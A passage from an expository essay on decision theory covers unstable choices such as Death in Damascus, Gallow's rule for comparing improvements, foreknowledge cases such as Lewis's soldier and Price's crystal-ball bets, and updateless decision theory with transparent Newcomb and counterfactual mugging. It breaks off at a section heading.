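Damascus has the higher U if *a* is below 0.8, and Aleppo does if *a* is above 0.8. Deliberation increases the initial difference. Someone who starts at 0.75 becomes certain that she will go to Damascus and has a 90% chance of cake. Someone who starts at 0.85 becomes certain that she will go to Aleppo and has a 60% chance. Both have reached an equilibrium, so requiring agents to settle their credences doesn't help the second traveller.

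Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, who favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, criticised the causal theory's handling of such cases in a 2016 paper on "self-reinforcing and self-frustrating" decisions. Gallow doesn't endorse their arguments, but he shares their dissatisfaction. One causalist reply is that the traveller's initial leaning is evidence of what her godmother foresaw. If she starts out 85% confident that she will go to Aleppo, the cake is probably there, and she ought to go.

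Gallow accepts that this is sometimes true. But if the traveller always ends up choosing by Jeffrey's rule, she will go to Damascus whichever way she leaned at first, so her initial leaning is no evidence of what she will choose or where the cake is. Her choice would still be irrational by Lewis's rule.

A second reply appeals to Joyce's view that a deliberating agent may set her credences about her own acts by forming intentions, whatever her track record suggests. Gallow thinks this makes the problem worse. If the traveller may become confident that she will go to Damascus, and may then go there, it is hard to see why she should be forbidden to choose Damascus now, as Lewis's rule requires while *a* is above 0.8.

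Even the number of roads to each city can affect the choice under Lewis's rule. Suppose that five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one leads to Damascus, and that the traveller starts with equal credence in taking each. Her credence in going to Aleppo is 5/6, so under Lewis's rule she goes there. If each city had only one road and she gave each a credence of 0.5, she would go to Damascus. A causal theorist can reply that an extra road shouldn't affect her credence in going to Aleppo. But that adds a requirement on credences that Lewis's formula doesn't contain.

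### Paying to be unpredictable

Ahmed's objection in *Dicing with Death* (2014) concerns the coin. It seems better to hide from someone who can't predict where you will hide than from someone who can, but he argues that causal decision theory implies that it isn't.

Suppose that the man in Damascus can travel for free, and that for a fee of 0.05 he can have a fair coin choose his city. Death can't foresee how the coin will land. Then U(coin) = 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. But Death is in one of the two cities, so whatever the man's credences are, at least one city has a U of 0.5 or more. The coin never has the highest U, so a man who follows Lewis's rule never buys it. Yet people who buy the coin survive 50% of the time, compared with 10% for people who choose for themselves.

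A causal theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the man could have gone to the safe city for free, whereas he paid for the coin and it gave him only an even chance of going there. That is true but less persuasive here. The two-boxer knows that taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did, but the man doesn't know which city is safe, and each time he decides on one, he gets evidence that he is wrong.

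Gallow discusses a similar three-box case that draws on one by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. Box C always contains $40. If a predictor called the Frustrator expected the agent to choose A, she put $100 in B and nothing in A. If she expected B, she put $100 in A and nothing in B. If she expected C, she put $40 in each of A and B. She is right 80% of the time, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the two boxes the agent didn't choose.

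Someone who takes A or B should expect only 0.1 × $100 + 0.1 × $40 = $14. But whatever her credences about her choice, at least one of A and B has a U of at least $42, so Lewis's rule never recommends C, the safe $40. The rule is also oddly sensitive to which options are available. An agent who always starts with equal credences in her options will prefer C when choosing between A and C or between B and C, but not when choosing among all three.

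In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon argues that the appeal of box C is a case of risk aversion, which produced counterexamples before causal decision theory existed. Causal theorists who think risk aversion is rational can use a version of the theory that allows for it, and those who think it is irrational can explain the intuition away, as they already do in other cases.

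This is a reasonable reply about box C, which offers a guaranteed sum. It is harder to apply to Ahmed's coin, because tossing the coin is also a gamble between life and death. By the man's own credences, the better city gives him at least as good a chance of survival as the coin and costs nothing, so even a strong dislike of risk gives him no reason to pay for the coin. He would need another reason, such as an aversion to relying on credences that he knows will change once he has chosen.

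### Managing news about improvement

Gallow's own remedy lets causal theorists manage one kind of news, about how much an act would improve the world compared with the alternative.

For acts A and B, he first defines how much more A would improve things than B would, by the agent's current credences:

I(A, B) = Σ C(K) · [V(A and K) − V(B and K)]

This is just U(A) − U(B), so nothing has changed so far. He then asks how large the improvement would look on the supposition that the agent chooses A:

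I_A(A, B) = Σ C(K|A) · [V(A and K) − V(B and K)]

Finally he compares this with the improvement that B would seem to make on the supposition that she chooses B:

N(A, B) = I_A(A, B) − I_B(B, A)

If N(A, B) is above zero, she has reason to prefer A. If it is below zero, she has reason to prefer B.

Take Death in Damascus with the costly journey. If the man goes to Aleppo, he should expect 0 there, and should think that staying would have given him 0.9. So I_A(Aleppo, Damascus) = −0.9. If he stays, he should expect 0.1, and should think that going would have given him 0.8. So I_D(Damascus, Aleppo) = −0.7. Then:

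N(Aleppo, Damascus) = −0.9 − (−0.7) = −0.2

Both acts bring bad news, but the news is worse if he travels, so he should stay in Damascus. His initial leaning makes no difference, because the formula uses only credences conditional on his acts.

The same calculation implies that Paul should not press the button, because −94.5 is much worse than −8.9. It also implies that the traveller should go to Damascus for her cake, that box C is a better choice than the Frustrator's other boxes, and that the man should buy Ahmed's coin if he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city when he buys it. In Newcomb's problem, it still implies taking both boxes, since N(two boxes, one box) = 1,000 − (−1,000) = 2,000.

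David Barnett reached the same rule for choices between two acts. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, also tried to accommodate Egan's cases while staying close to the causal theory. Gallow notes that Wedgwood's theory agrees with his own in two-act choices if it measures each act against the average of the two.

With three or more acts, these comparisons can go round in a circle. In one of Gallow's examples the agent has reason to prefer P to Q with a strength of 115, Q to R with a strength of 80, and R to P with a strength of 15. He thinks that circular preferences are irrational, so he borrows a method from voting theory. The agent lists her reasons from strongest to weakest and works down the list, striking out any preference that would complete a circle with those above it. Here she strikes out the preference for R over P, and P comes out best. (A further procedure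 deals with reasons of equal strength.)

### What Gallow's theory gives up

Gallow's theory can rank a ratifiable act last. Suppose an agent must choose one of three shells, F, G and H. There is always $1 under F, and a perfect predictor has decided what to put under the other two. If he expected her to choose F, he left G and H empty. If he expected G, he put $9 under G and $10 under H, and if he expected H, he put $9 under H and $10 under G. F is the only ratifiable choice, because anyone who takes G or H will wish she had taken the other. Gallow's theory recommends G or H. This is only a small drawback, since most people would rather have $9 with some regret than $1 without any.

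The theory can also recommend an act that does worse than another in every state, which is harder for a causal theorist to accept. In another case from Spencer and Wells, the agent points at a black box or a white box and gets what is in it. The Frustrator has put $100 in the box that she expected the agent not to choose. She is always right about people who point with their left hand, but right only half the time about people who point with their right. Pointing with the right hand costs a small fee, which we can set at $1:

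| | She predicted black | She predicted white |
|---|---|---|
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | −$1 | $99 |
| White, right hand | $99 | −$1 |

Pointing at either box with the right hand pays $1 less than pointing at the same box with the left, whatever the Frustrator predicted. But people who use their left hand always get nothing, while people who use their right get $49 on average. On Gallow's theory, the agent should use her right hand. She has a reason of strength 98 to prefer the right hand and black to the left hand and white, and another to prefer the right hand and white to the left hand and black. Her reasons to save $1 by using her left hand have a strength of only 2. These preferences form a circle, so the stronger reasons override the weaker ones.

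Gallow defends this result by comparing it to a case in which God offers you as many days in heaven as you want. Whatever number you name, a higher one would be better, but that can't make every choice irrational. He says that a consideration that counts against every option counts against none of them. The agent in the Frustrator's game likewise has some reason to prefer a different option, whichever one she picks.

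Dominance was the main argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If a causal theorist can set it aside when the people who follow it win nothing, a one-boxer will ask why he may not set it aside for the same reason. Gallow can reply that someone who takes both boxes never gets evidence that another act would have been better, whereas someone who points at the black box with her left hand becomes certain that she should have pointed at the white one. His theory also never violates dominance when there are only two acts, because the better act then always has the higher N.

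Some philosophers think that this is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes, and Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares propose functional decision theory, which allows taking one box, to deal with such problems. Spencer has also objected that Gallow's and Barnett's proposal sometimes forbids an act that the agent will perform, even though that act has better prospects than any other given that she will perform it. Gallow argued in 2024 that any decision theory that removes the instability must, like his, reject the sure-thing principle. This principle is a form of dominance which says that an agent who would prefer one act to another whether or not some event occurs should also prefer it when she doesn't know whether the event occurs.

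## Choosing with advance knowledge of the outcome

In the cases so far, the agent's evidence has come from the past, such as a gene, a first leaning, or a prediction made weeks ago. Lewis set aside cases in which the evidence comes from the future, calling them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow says that you have foreknowledge when you know something about a future event and that event itself caused your belief. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't count, because that belief comes from past winters. Hearing about the snow from a time traveller who watched it fall would count. Gallow calls any source of foreknowledge an oracle, however it works. Even if foreknowledge is impossible, someone could reasonably think she might have it, and she would still have to decide what to do. Her choice may influence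 the event she has learned about, whereas someone who looks into Newcomb's boxes before choosing can't influence what is in them.

### The soldier and the armour

Lewis gave his example in a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, who printed it in *Letters from Long Ago* (2009). A soldier can spend everything she has on armour before a battle. The armour would greatly improve her chances of survival, but she would be a pauper if she lived. A source she has excellent reason to trust then tells her that she will survive, but not whether she will have bought the armour. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether she should buy it, and that there were excellent reasons both ways.

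In his reply, Rabinowicz supposed that survival is worth 100, that poverty subtracts 10, and that the chance of survival is 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. Before the soldier hears the news, buying is worth 56.7 and keeping the money 33.3, so both Jeffrey's rule and Lewis's rule recommend buying the armour. Afterwards, she is certain to survive whichever act she supposes she performs. V(buy) is then 90 and V(keep the money) is 100, so Jeffrey's rule recommends keeping the money.

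Lewis's formula, taken literally, gives the same figures. The soldier knows how survival depends on her choice, so she gives credence to only one dependency hypothesis, K, that armour raises her chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3. U(buy) therefore equals V(buy and K). But the credences used to calculate V(buy and K) already include the news that she will survive, so the increase in her chance of survival under K no longer affects the result.

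The problem arises even if the oracle is imperfect. Suppose it misjudges 1% of those who will live and 1% of those who will die. The soldier's credence in survival is then 0.995 with armour and 0.980 without, and keeping the money still scores higher, 98.0 to 89.5. The formulas recommend armour only if the error rate is above about 7.5%.

### What Lewis's theory assumes

Lewis didn't intend his rule for such cases. He believed that in other cases it was equivalent to Howard Sobel's version of causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by the chances they would have if the agent performed the act. Chance here means objective probability, such as a fair coin's 50% probability of landing heads. The two versions agree if the agent's credence in each outcome, given an act and a dependency hypothesis, matches the outcome's chance under that hypothesis. The soldier's credences don't match, because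 she knows that her chance of surviving without armour is 1/3 but is certain that she will survive if she goes without it.

Lewis could not dismiss such agents as irrational, since he wanted decision theory to advise people whose beliefs are unfounded, and he did not want to dismiss them either. He told Rabinowicz that time travel and precognition are logically possible, and that the right evidence could convince a perfectly rational person that they were real. He worried that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might presuppose something that fails in these cases. He also doubted that the appeal of keeping the money was just the one-boxer's mistake again.

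One way to avoid this problem is to weight outcomes by chances alone, as Sobel's formula does. The news then makes no difference, and the soldier buys her armour. But this is a terrible rule in another of Gallow's cases, where an oracle tells an agent that a fair coin will land tails. For $50, she can buy a bet that pays $150 if it lands heads. Going by the chances, her expected profit is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so she should buy a bet that she knows she will lose.

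Rabinowicz proposed a middle way, based on an idea of Sobel's, which uses what he calls centred chances. If the agent does perform an act, whatever outcome actually follows has a centred chance of 1. If she doesn't, the centred chance of an outcome is the chance it would have had if she had performed the act, given everything that happens independently of her choice. Let *b* be the soldier's credence, after hearing the news, that she will buy the armour. Then:

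U(buy) = b × 90 + (1 − b) × 56.7

U(keep the money) = b × 33.3 + (1 − b) × 100

If she is going to buy the armour, the news means she will survive wearing it, and without it she would have had only a 1/3 chance of surviving. If she is going to keep her money, the news means she will survive without armour, and buying it would have given her a 1/3 chance of dying.

| Weights used | Buy | Keep the money |
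|---|---|---|
| Credences given the act, including the news | 90 | 100 |
| Ordinary chances | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| Centred chances, b = 0.3 | 66.7 | 80 |
| Centred chances, b = 0.6 | 76.7 | 60 |

Buying has the higher U when *b* is above 13/30, or about 0.43. The news raises *b*, because survival is evidence of having worn armour. If the soldier was 30% confident beforehand that she would buy it, she is now 46% confident and should buy. If she was 25% confident, she is now 40% confident and should not. Rabinowicz admitted that this dependence on the agent's credence seems very strange, but pointed out that Death in Damascus has it too.

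### Price's argument from chance

Lewis was more definite about evidence from the future when he wrote about chance. According to his Principal Principle, if you know the chance of an outcome, your credence in that outcome should equal its chance. He made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, such as a crystal ball's, which gives you information about the outcome beyond its chance. He thought it would be an "obvious blunder" to keep your credence in heads at 0.5 if you learned that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's decision rule.

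In Price's example, God offers an agent a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if she bets on heads and wins, and $50 if she bets on tails and wins. Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully tells her that the coin lands tails on 99% of the occasions when she bets. Based on the coin's 50% chances, betting on heads has an expected value of $50 and betting on tails $25, but based on Satan's evidence the values are $1 and $49.50.

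If the agent has to bet, her credence in heads is 0.01 and Lewis's rule recommends tails. If she is also allowed not to bet, which she has no reason to choose, Satan's information only concerns what happens *if* she bets, while Lewis's rule uses unconditional credences. Price says that the only unconditional credence available is 0.5, so the rule recommends heads. Lewis could recommend heads in both games, which would ignore inadmissible evidence; tails in both, which would violate his decision rule; or tails in the first and heads in the second, which would let a pointless extra option reverse the bet.

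This part of the argument depends on the agent having no credence about whether she will bet. Suppose instead that her credence that she will bet is *q*, and that the coin is fair if she doesn't. Her credence in heads is then 0.5 − 0.49*q*, and tails has the higher U whenever *q* is above 0.34. Since the bet is free, she should be almost sure that she will take it, so Lewis's rule recommends tails in both games. Price can't accept this reply, because he agrees with Levi that an agent can't have credences about what she will choose while she is deliberating.

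When outcomes are a matter of chance, Lewis's dependency hypotheses specify only the chances, so there is just one hypothesis here, that the coin is fair. U(tails) is then V(tails and the coin is fair), but the formula doesn't specify whether to calculate this from the chances or from Satan's evidence. Using the chances ignores what the agent knows, while using the evidence lets in the kind of news that Lewis meant to exclude.

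In Price's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box will contain $1 million if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and Satan reports that it lands tails for 99% of one-boxers and heads for 99% of two-boxers. If the only dependency hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the agent's credences follow Satan's report, then Lewis's own formula gives an expected value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If the hypotheses are instead "heads" and "tails", taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

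Price allows that a causal theorist might treat the two games differently. A one-boxer who finds the million could have had another $1,000, whereas someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads.

### Causation from the agent's point of view

Price's remedy extends a proposal by the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on what credence the evidence supports. On this proposal no evidence is inadmissible, because the chance of tails given Satan's report is already high. Price similarly holds that B depends causally on A if an expert deciding whether to do A would think that doing it makes a difference to the probability of B. Lewis had insisted that nobody should call something "chance" without showing how knowledge of it could constrain rational credence. Price likewise expects anyone who calls something "causation" to show how knowledge of it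 could constrain rational choice.

On this view, someone facing a sufficiently uncanny predictor does influence what is in the box, and causal decision theory tells her to take one box. Price lets others keep the usual meaning of "cause", as long as they accept that following causal decision theory is sometimes irrational.

To identify these cases, Price imagines assigning people to the options at random. If people assigned to take one box would still find the million, the correlation counts as causal. Assigning people to abstain from smoking would not make the lesion rarer among them, so Susan should smoke. A realistic predictor would not foresee random assignments, so Price would take both boxes against such a predictor.

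By his definition, the soldier's survival doesn't depend on armour, because she is certain that she will survive with or without it. It is hard to believe that an oracle's prediction stops armour from protecting people. Price argues, following Michael Dummett, that an agent can't coherently claim to know about an event that her choice will influence, because she could choose so as to make the claim false. But the soldier can't do that at will, since she might survive whatever she chooses.

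Price and Liu (2018) turn the demand into a dilemma in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*. They use Dummett's example of a man who finds that his letters are never bills if he says "Click!" before opening them. Suppose that saying it costs him twopence. If a causal theorist calls this a waste of money because causes can't come after their effects, she must explain why rational choice should respect that restriction. If she instead defines causes as whatever it is rational to use as means, she can't appeal to causation to show that the man is irrational.

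Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, reply that one can coherently keep both causal reasoning and two-boxing in cases of foreknowledge. They think that missing out on riches can make a rational person look absurd without making her irrational, and that one-boxers can look absurd in the same way for leaving $1,000 behind. Their reply defends the causal theorist's consistency, but doesn't provide the explanation that Price and Liu ask for.

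### Hitchcock's and Stern's amendments

Other philosophers have kept the usual view of causation and changed the decision rule. Gallow discusses two such proposals, by Christopher Hitchcock (2016) and Reuben Stern (2021), which differ from standard causal decision theory only when the agent has foreknowledge.

Hitchcock's rule changes the order of the calculation. Suppose Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of the gifts, and an oracle tells you that the gift you choose contains the toy. Before hearing this, you gave a credence of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of where the toy is and where the sticker goes. You care only about getting the toy, which is worth 1.

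In the standard causal theory, you update on the news first. You then have credence 1/2 that you have the toy and will put the sticker on your own gift, and 1/2 that your sister has the toy and you will put the sticker on hers. The sticker can't move the toy, so both acts have a U of 0.5. Hitchcock first supposes that you put the sticker on your own gift, while you are still equally likely to have the toy or the coal. He then updates on the news, which rules out the coal. Putting the sticker on your own gift therefore scores 1, and putting it on your sister's scores 0.

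Gallow objects that this is managing the news. Suppose your sister has the sticker instead and pays $90 to put it on her own gift. If you could see inside both gifts, you would think she had wasted her money, whichever of you had the toy.

Stern's rule instead holds the foreknown event fixed while you consider each act. In his example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle says your lungs will blacken. Stern concludes that you may as well enjoy smoking. Gallow adds the assumption that almost nothing but smoking blackens lungs. The oracle's news is then a sign that you will smoke, and smoking will probably kill you. If you refrain, you should conclude that the news was wrong or misleading.

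A simpler case shows the same weakness. You can take $1 or $100, and an oracle says that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold the prediction fixed, you will be $100 richer even supposing you take the $1, so Stern's rule permits taking the $1. In the soldier's case, both amended rules give 90 for buying and 100 for keeping the money, which is also Jeffrey's answer.

### Old problems in a new form

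Gallow thinks that causal decision theory needs no amendment specifically for foreknowledge. In the bet on the fair coin, the mistake is to assume that what would happen if you bet always depends only on the chances. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, you would have won had you bet, because betting would not have changed how it landed. Likewise, if an oracle says that the coin will land tails, you would lose $50 by betting, and Lewis's rule recommends refusing the bet once "tails" is part of the dependency hypothesis.

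Gallow reports that Jack Spencer (2020) also wants the theory to recommend refusing this bet, but does so by denying that certain kinds of foreknowledge are possible. Spencer holds that if you really know the coin will land tails, its chance of landing heads is zero, not 50%. That solves the problem of the bet but is less helpful to the soldier, who still needs to know what her chance of survival would be under the option she doesn't take.

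When the agent's choice does influence the foreknown event, Gallow finds the same instability as in Damascus. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which has a 2/3 chance of heads, or a white coin, which has a 2/3 chance of tails. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you neither win nor lose money. An oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. If *b* is your credence that you will flip the black coin, the black coin's U is 30 − 120*b* and the white coin's U is 0. The rule therefore recommends black if *b* is below 0.25 and white if it is above.

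Black isn't obviously wrong, because you know only that the coin you *actually* flip will land tails, not that it will land tails whatever you do. If you flip the white one, you learn nothing about how the black one would have landed, and you have turned down a bet worth $30. Choosing either option is evidence that the other would have been better, as in Death in Damascus. The armour case is more like Cake in Damascus, because choosing either option is evidence that it was the better one.

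Gallow makes a good case that foreknowledge doesn't create this instability. But he needs a more exact account than Lewis gave of what would happen under each act, so he defends a revised causal theory, not Lewis's original formula.

### Acting on the news

Someone who uses Lewis's rule should first ask whether her choice can influence the event she has heard about. If it can't, she should treat the news like any other evidence and include the event itself in her dependency hypotheses. She will then refuse a bet she knows she would lose, and won't pay for a sticker.

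If her choice does influence the event, the news concerns only the act she will actually perform, so the soldier shouldn't assume that she will survive whether or not she buys the armour. She should use centred chances, but then the answer depends on how likely she thinks she is to buy it. To avoid that, she can compare improvements, as Gallow proposed for the Damascus cases. Supposing she buys the armour, buying is better by 90 − 33.3 = 56.7. Supposing she keeps her money, keeping it is better by 100 − 56.7 = 43.3. The first figure is larger by 13.3, so she should buy.

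The best argument for keeping the money is the evidentialist's point that everyone who hears a true report of survival lives, and that those without armour are better off by 10. But soldiers without armour are only half as likely to survive, and so half as likely to hear such a report.

Finally, she shouldn't keep believing news that her own deliberation would undermine. If an oracle says she will take $1 when she could take $100, she should take the $100 and conclude that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered what it said.

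## Choosing a policy before taking the evidence into account

The soldier hears the oracle's news and then works out what it means for her choice. An updateless agent instead decides, before any news arrives, how to respond to each report it might hear, and then follows that plan. If the soldier compares the policy of buying armour whatever she hears with the policy of never buying it, their values are the 56.7 and 33.3 she started with, and the report that she will survive doesn't change them.

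### The procedure

An agent who chooses this way begins by listing her policies. Two acts and two possible observations give four policies, while two acts and ten observations give 1,024. She then follows whichever policy has the highest value by her prior credences, the ones she held before observing anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as:

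EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Each E is a complete history of the world, U(E) is how much the agent wants that history, and M(f, E) is how likely that history is if she follows f. The sum doesn't depend on what she has observed, so she needs to do the calculation only once.

The idea comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong. Dai models the agent as a program, S, that takes its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. A possible world is a larger program that runs S as a part. The agent considers how each of these larger programs would run if S returned each possible output for the input it has received, and it returns the output whose results it likes best. It still counts the worlds that its input rules out, unless nothing in them depends on its output for that input.

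An agent that chooses its policy first can still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball will be red and is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to say 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red and 5/9 if it was white. Ordinary updating gives the same answers, but this agent reaches them without updating because its policy can give a different answer for each sequence of draws.

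In general, if an agent's act after one observation doesn't affect what happens in situations where she observes something else, she can pick the best act for each observation separately. Choosing a policy in advance then gives the same result as updating first and choosing afterwards. The two methods give different results when an act has consequences in situations other than the one in which she performs it, typically because somebody has predicted it.

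### From acts to policies

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, used prior credences but chose one act at a time. In February 2010 he replaced it with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy, because an agent using the first version could fail to coordinate with itself.

In an example from LessWrong's entry on the theory, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and lets her ask for $10 or $20. She gets the money only if she would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose it lands heads, and her credence that she would have asked for $10 on tails is *q*, whatever she asks for now. Asking for $10 is worth 10*q* and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − *q*), so under UDT 1.0 she asks for $10 if *q* is above 2/3. Under UDT 1.1, she instead compares the four policies and chooses to ask for $20 either way, which is worth $20. Asking for $10 either way is worth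 $10, and asking for different amounts is worth nothing.

In Dai's own example, two copies of an agent receive different inputs and succeed only if they give different outputs. Knowing that they think alike doesn't help them, because their outputs need to differ. The policy of giving A on the first input and B on the second solves the problem. The reverse policy works equally well, but both copies will choose the same one because they run the same program. Some defenders of UDT 1.0 pointed out that an agent with suitable beliefs about its own outputs would also succeed, but its builder would have had to work out the solution first and put it into those beliefs.

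### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Policies matter more when the agent can see what the predictor has done. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor has put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would leave the thousand on seeing the million. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the four policies have these values:

| If the million is there | If it isn't | Value of the policy |
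|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

An updateless agent who values policies this way follows the first one. She will nearly always find the million, and will then turn down a thousand dollars that she can see.

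Neither Jeffrey's rule nor Lewis's would let her do that. Once she sees the million, she has credence 1 that it is there, whichever act she supposes, so V and U are both $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one. If she sees an empty box, both rules favour taking the thousand. A follower of either rule therefore takes both boxes whatever she sees, and since the predictor expects this, she usually sees an empty box.

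Gibbard and Harper used a transparent version to show that evidentialists are open to the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" as well. In their version, described by Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, the predictor simply forecasts whether the agent will take one box or two. That small difference changes which policy is best. If the agent would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing none, either forecast would come true, and Meacham assumes that a stingy predictor would then leave the box empty. To get the million, she has to be ready to take just the one box even when it is empty. (He excludes people who would do the opposite, since no forecast about them could be right.)

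### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

An evidentialist who could bind herself before seeing the boxes would commit to taking only one. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that when a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the fault lies in that inability rather than in the rule. Meacham rejects this defence because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision. He doesn't see how her success excuses bad advice to someone without those options.

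Meacham describes a rule, "cohesive decision theory", that prescribes the same act for both agents. An agent does what she would have bound herself to do, judging by her initial credences and utilities, whether or not she ever had the chance to bind herself. This is very close to UDT, though Meacham doesn't use programs. Like the older rules, it only specifies which act to perform, so it requires no willpower or earlier planning.

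One of the cases he discusses, from Arntzenius, shows how this can stop misleading news from leading Jeffrey's rule to bad bets. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Jeffrey's rule favours the Red Sox whichever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox, and can expect to be $7 down after ten games. Before she hears any predictions, a policy of betting on the Yankees whatever the predictor says is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, so if she follows it she can expect to be $7 up.

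Choosing a policy can also help when there is no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, half the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so under either standard rule she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she instead adopts a policy of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping, she gets almost the whole apple and stays in Eden. No policy is best, because taking one more piece would always be slightly better than stopping, so Meacham allows any policy whose value is close enough to the limit of 1.

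He admits that his rule has awkward results too. An alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar would do best to go there and not drink. The rule ranks policies assuming that she will carry them out, so under the rule she should go, even if she believes that she will start drinking there. An agent with such doubts should list only the policies she expects to keep to, but then she needs credences about her own future acts.

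### Counterfactual mugging

In the transparent-box problem, the updateless agent gives up a thousand dollars but gets a million. In a harder case for the theory, she pays and gets nothing. Vladimir Nesov published this case in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, five months before Dai's post.

A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the $100.

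If Omega is never wrong, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. If Omega's accuracy is R, paying is worth $5,000R − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − R), so paying is the better policy whenever R is above 0.505.

After the toss, she should keep her $100 under both Jeffrey's rule and Lewis's rule, because she knows the coin landed tails and she will get nothing in return. Under UDT, she should pay. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts it, learning that she is in the tails world "doesn't affect anything", because the heads world still counts for as much as before.

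The advice of the standard rules depends on when Omega asks. LessWrong's entry treats the prediction as a detailed scan of the agent. If she can commit herself before the scan, both rules tell her to agree to pay, since her commitment will influence what Omega finds. Between the scan and the toss, Jeffrey's rule still tells her to agree, because her answer is evidence of what the scan showed, but Lewis's rule tells her to refuse. After tails, both refuse. (This assumes that she is sure she isn't Omega's simulation. If she isn't sure, the standard rules may also tell her to pay, for the reason Neal gave in Newcomb's problem.)

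The $4,950 figure assumes that the agent knows about Omega's game but not how the coin landed. A fully updateless agent would go back further, to before she knew that Omega existed. Meacham considers using the first credences she ever had, but he finds them arbitrary and prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Given those credences, a being that rewards people for refusing to pay may seem just as likely as one that rewards them for paying, and she would then have no reason to hand over $100. The value of the policy therefore depends on credences that few people could specify.

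### What choosing a policy leaves open

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing that bears on her choice, so her only two policies, taking one box and taking both, are the same as her two acts. Moving from acts to policies therefore doesn't settle the original dispute. The dispute becomes a question about M(f, E), the likelihood of history E if the agent follows policy f.

If she reads that likelihood evidentially, as her credence in the history conditional on following the policy, she should take one box, as under Jeffrey's rule. If she reads it causally, taking one box is better when she judges from a time before the prediction, because her policy then influences what the predictor does, but taking both is better once the prediction has happened, as it was for Lewis.

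The same reasoning applies to the other cases. Let p be her credence, before she looks, that the million is in the transparent box. If her policy can't change p, taking both boxes when the million is there raises the policy's value by $1,000p. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying carries a 50% chance of losing $100 and brings no benefit, if it is valued causally after the prediction.

| How she values policies | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
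|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentially | One box | One box | Pay |
| Causally, from before the prediction | One box | One box | Pay |
| Causally, from after the prediction | Both boxes | Both boxes | Refuse |

Meacham describes both evidential and causal versions of his theory, and an "updateless" agent who follows the causal version can still take both boxes. He notes that if the predictor acted before the agent was born, a causal theorist who could bind herself would take both, because she could never have influenced the prediction.

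Dai's answer is closer to Jeffrey's than to Lewis's. LessWrong's entry quotes Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, as saying that Dai wants an approach based on conditional credences, in which the agent is uncertain about logical facts as well as empirical ones. In functional decision theory, the agent instead considers what would follow if its decision procedure returned a different output. Both approaches are meant to connect the choice with a prediction that it doesn't cause, and both recommend taking one box if the predictor worked by running the same procedure.

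### A program that chooses policies

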